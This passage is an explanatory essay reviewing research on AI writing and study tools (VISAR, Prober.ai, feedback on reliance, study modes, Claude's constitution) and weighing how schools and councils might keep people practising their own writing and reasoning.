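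No students have used Prober.ai in a controlled test, so its effects on learning and continued use are unknown. The tool keeps detailed records of essays, defences and revisions, which should make a trial fairly easy to run. Results from similar chatbots are mixed. In Li's experiment, questions from a chatbot improved the group discussions that followed, but in Jin's, guiding questions made no measurable difference to unaided writing.

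### Mapping an argument

A different kind of tool helps writers see the structure of an argument. VISAR displays an essay as a diagram in which boxes hold claims and evidence, and lines show how they relate. A change to either the diagram or the text updates the other. VISAR's AI can suggest ways to develop a point, offer evidence or counterarguments, look for weak logic, and write deliberately rough drafts.

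Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool*, tried VISAR with 49 students in three classes of a first-year university writing course, for one week per class. The students had already drafted an essay on a topic of their choice. About 71% of the actions VISAR recorded were changes to the diagram, and only 6% were requests for a new draft. Yang and colleagues conclude that students "naturally choose" the features that keep them thinking.

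Counting actions exaggerates this, much as counting messages does for ChatGPT, because correcting a few words in a box counts as one action and so does having the AI write a new draft. Students also made little use of the features closest to public reasoning. Over 66 writing sessions, they asked for counterarguments 51 times and for a check on weak logic 45 times.

An experienced English teacher marked the 37 essays that contained a substantial argument. Students who asked for more targeted suggestions (evidence, counterarguments or weak points) tended to make clearer claims, and those who regenerated drafts more often tended to make less clear ones. Of the five qualities the teacher marked, students were weakest at dealing with the opposing view. Asking for suggestions had no detectable relationship with how well they did this, but students who worked more on their diagrams did it better.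 Perhaps laying out both sides helps people see what they have left unanswered, whereas a counterargument from AI is easy to paste in and forget. But students chose which features to use, so those who cared more about the other side may have spent more time on their diagrams.

Fourteen students also took a quiz on argumentative writing before and after the week, and their average rose from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 8. This is weak evidence that VISAR taught them anything, because the quiz was the same both times, the students were taking a course on this subject, and there was no comparison class. The questions were also about rules, such as whether a rebuttal needs its own paragraph, and people can know that rule without being able to write a rebuttal. The researchers didn't test whether students wrote better arguments without VISAR afterwards, or whether anyone kept using it after the week ended.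 One student reported noticing similar problems in essays written without it, which would be a good sign if it were common.

### Showing people how much they rely on AI

In the autocomplete experiments, warning people that the assistant was biased did not protect them. Telling people about their own behaviour may work better. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only if they asked.

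After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message written by AI. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and pointed out something to notice about their understanding. A chart showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message never told them to use AI less. Some participants, including half of those who saw the messages, could earn points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for guidance or no help, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

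| Practice with | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Across the combined groups, people who got feedback scored about 66% on the test, and those who had AI without feedback scored about 60%. The gap is small, and the evidence for it only moderately strong. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-sided tests, the results for both answer requests and test scores would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even with feedback, people did no better than those who had practised without AI.

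With feedback, about as many people asked for at least one answer, but they were less likely to keep asking. People who had asked for one answer also asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. The points led people to use the assistant on fewer problems, but did not significantly change how often they asked for answers or how well they did on the test. The points had no cash value, so a real reward might work differently.

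The group with AI alone did only slightly worse than the group with no AI, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for the answer discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of this group ever asked for it, whereas most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment had used AI mainly to get answers. The gap may also have been small because Maier's participants knew they would be tested without the assistant, while Liu's lost theirs without warning. People who expect a test have a reason to practise, but the cleaner doesn't face one unless the council invites residents to speak.

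The test came straight after practice, and nobody checked whether people asked for fewer answers once the messages stopped. The idea would also be harder to apply to writing. A request for the answer to a fraction problem is easy to recognise, but a writer who asks for "a few reasons" may be handing over most of the thinking or just adding to six reasons of their own. A useful message to a regular letter-writer might be that the assistant supplied the main argument in each of their last five letters.

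### Study modes and Claude's constitution

AI companies already offer tools based on some of these ideas. OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, promising to help users "work through problems step by step instead of just getting an answer". Google has Guided Learning and Anthropic has Learning Mode. All three emphasise guiding questions over finished answers.

Maier and colleagues list these modes as examples but cite no evidence about how many people use them or whether they learn more. The nearest test is Bastani's chatbot with guardrails. Pupils who used it avoided the loss suffered by those with an ordinary chatbot, but they were no better at mathematics than pupils with textbooks. They also couldn't choose which version they got, whereas students can leave Study Mode whenever it annoys them, which is probably when they are stuck and would learn most from continuing. Maier and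 colleagues therefore want ordinary assistants to tell users by default how much they are relying on them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Under this document, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, for example, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

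This is a sensible rule for a single request, and under it Claude would presumably write the cleaner's letter. It works less well for losses that build up over many requests. A person could endorse Claude's help with each of a hundred letters and still regret having forgotten how to write one. An assistant would have to look across many conversations to notice this, much as Maier's feedback draws on a whole practice session. The constitution states what Anthropic intends, so it isn't evidence about what happens to users' skills.

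### Changing the tool or changing the model

Liu and colleagues think "surface-level interventions" can't solve the problem. They compare AI assistants with a mentor whose student keeps coming back for solutions. A good mentor eventually notices that the student isn't learning and talks to them about it, whereas today's assistants keep answering. They want developers to build AI that promotes people's long-term ability as well as finishing the immediate task.

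The workarounds in Chen and Gero's experiment support this view, since people can easily get around an obstacle if they don't see its point. A model that could identify what someone was trying to learn might choose better moments to withhold help. Liu and colleagues distrust additions that leave the underlying model unchanged, but Maier's feedback was one of these, and it seems to have helped a little.

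Training a model to support users' long-term ability also requires measuring that ability. A company can see whether the cleaner liked the letter, but not how well the cleaner argues at a public meeting six months later. If it trains its models on what users like, the models will probably learn to write the letter for the cleaner. An assistant that decides when to withhold help also treats adults like pupils. The cleaner may have good reasons for wanting the letter now, and may get all the practice they need in union meetings.

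Another objection to tools that refuse to write is that people can learn from reading AI-written examples, as they did in Lira's cover-letter experiments. A tool like Prober.ai, which questions writers strictly, would withhold such examples from beginners, at least until they had defended their own attempts. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system.

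The two positions can be reconciled, because an example doesn't have to be about the writer's own topic. A tool could show the cleaner a good letter about a library closure, in which the writer concedes that few people visit on Mondays and asks the council to close it only then. The cleaner could see what a concession looks like but would still have to think of one about buses. None of these studies tested examples on a different topic. The cover-letter results make it plausible that such examples would help with layout, but whether they would also help with arguments matters more.

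### The appeal of less effort

Tools that make people practise have to compete with tools that don't. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared autocomplete suggestions with questions meant to help people reflect, in a study of 401 people writing about things they felt grateful for. People rated autocomplete as more usable, but those who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own. Some people overlooked the questions.

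The design may account for part of this, because a suggestion appeared in the text after the writer stopped typing for about one second, while a question took 20 seconds to appear unless the writer asked for one. But among the people with autocomplete, those who accepted more suggestions enjoyed the tool more and felt less in control of the writing. A company that judges its product by how much people like it would therefore have a reason to encourage writers to accept more suggestions.

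Students left to themselves also ask chatbots to generate text. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) gave 97 students two articles that disagreed about using predictive models in education, and had them write an essay combining the two. The students could use a chatbot however they liked. Requests to generate text were the most common kind, at 132 of 564 messages, though most messages asked for something else, such as an explanation or a summary. Twelve students did not use the chatbot at all. People vary a great deal in how much they want to delegate, and an optional practice tool will probably attract those who need it least.

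### What schools and public bodies can require

A writing tool can't stop its user from opening another one, so the researchers in these studies had to prevent that themselves. Christenson and colleagues had students write in person and told them to turn off AI extensions, and Poquet and colleagues had staff in the room to make sure nobody used other tools. Any benefit from limiting AI may therefore depend on someone enforcing the limit.

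Schools can make sure that pupils keep practising. The teachers in the VISAR classes introduced the tool only after students had written a draft, and one worried that using it too early "might do way too much of the work for them". A school can also have pupils write that draft in class, ask them to defend it aloud, and test them weeks later without AI. It can have them argue with classmates, which worked for Kuhn and Crowell's pupils without any AI. Pupils who know they will have to defend their essays also have a reason to use a questioning tool properly when unsupervised.

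A council has much less control over how people write. It can't supervise them, and banning AI would mostly shut out people who find writing hard. But it can choose what its form asks, such as which bus you take, what you would do without it, and what you think is the best reason for the cut. The cleaner could answer in five lines, without needing a chatbot to make them sound official. People could still paste the questions into ChatGPT, so the council might also phone some of those who write in and ask them to explain their answers. A call would suit the cleaner better than a public meeting at 7 pm.

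Councils and schools also buy software, so they could require a consultation tool to record residents' own views before showing them any AI text, and require suppliers to test whether people can explain their submissions without the tool. A company that added these steps on its own might lose users to an easier product, but no supplier would be at a disadvantage if all of them had to add the steps to win a contract.
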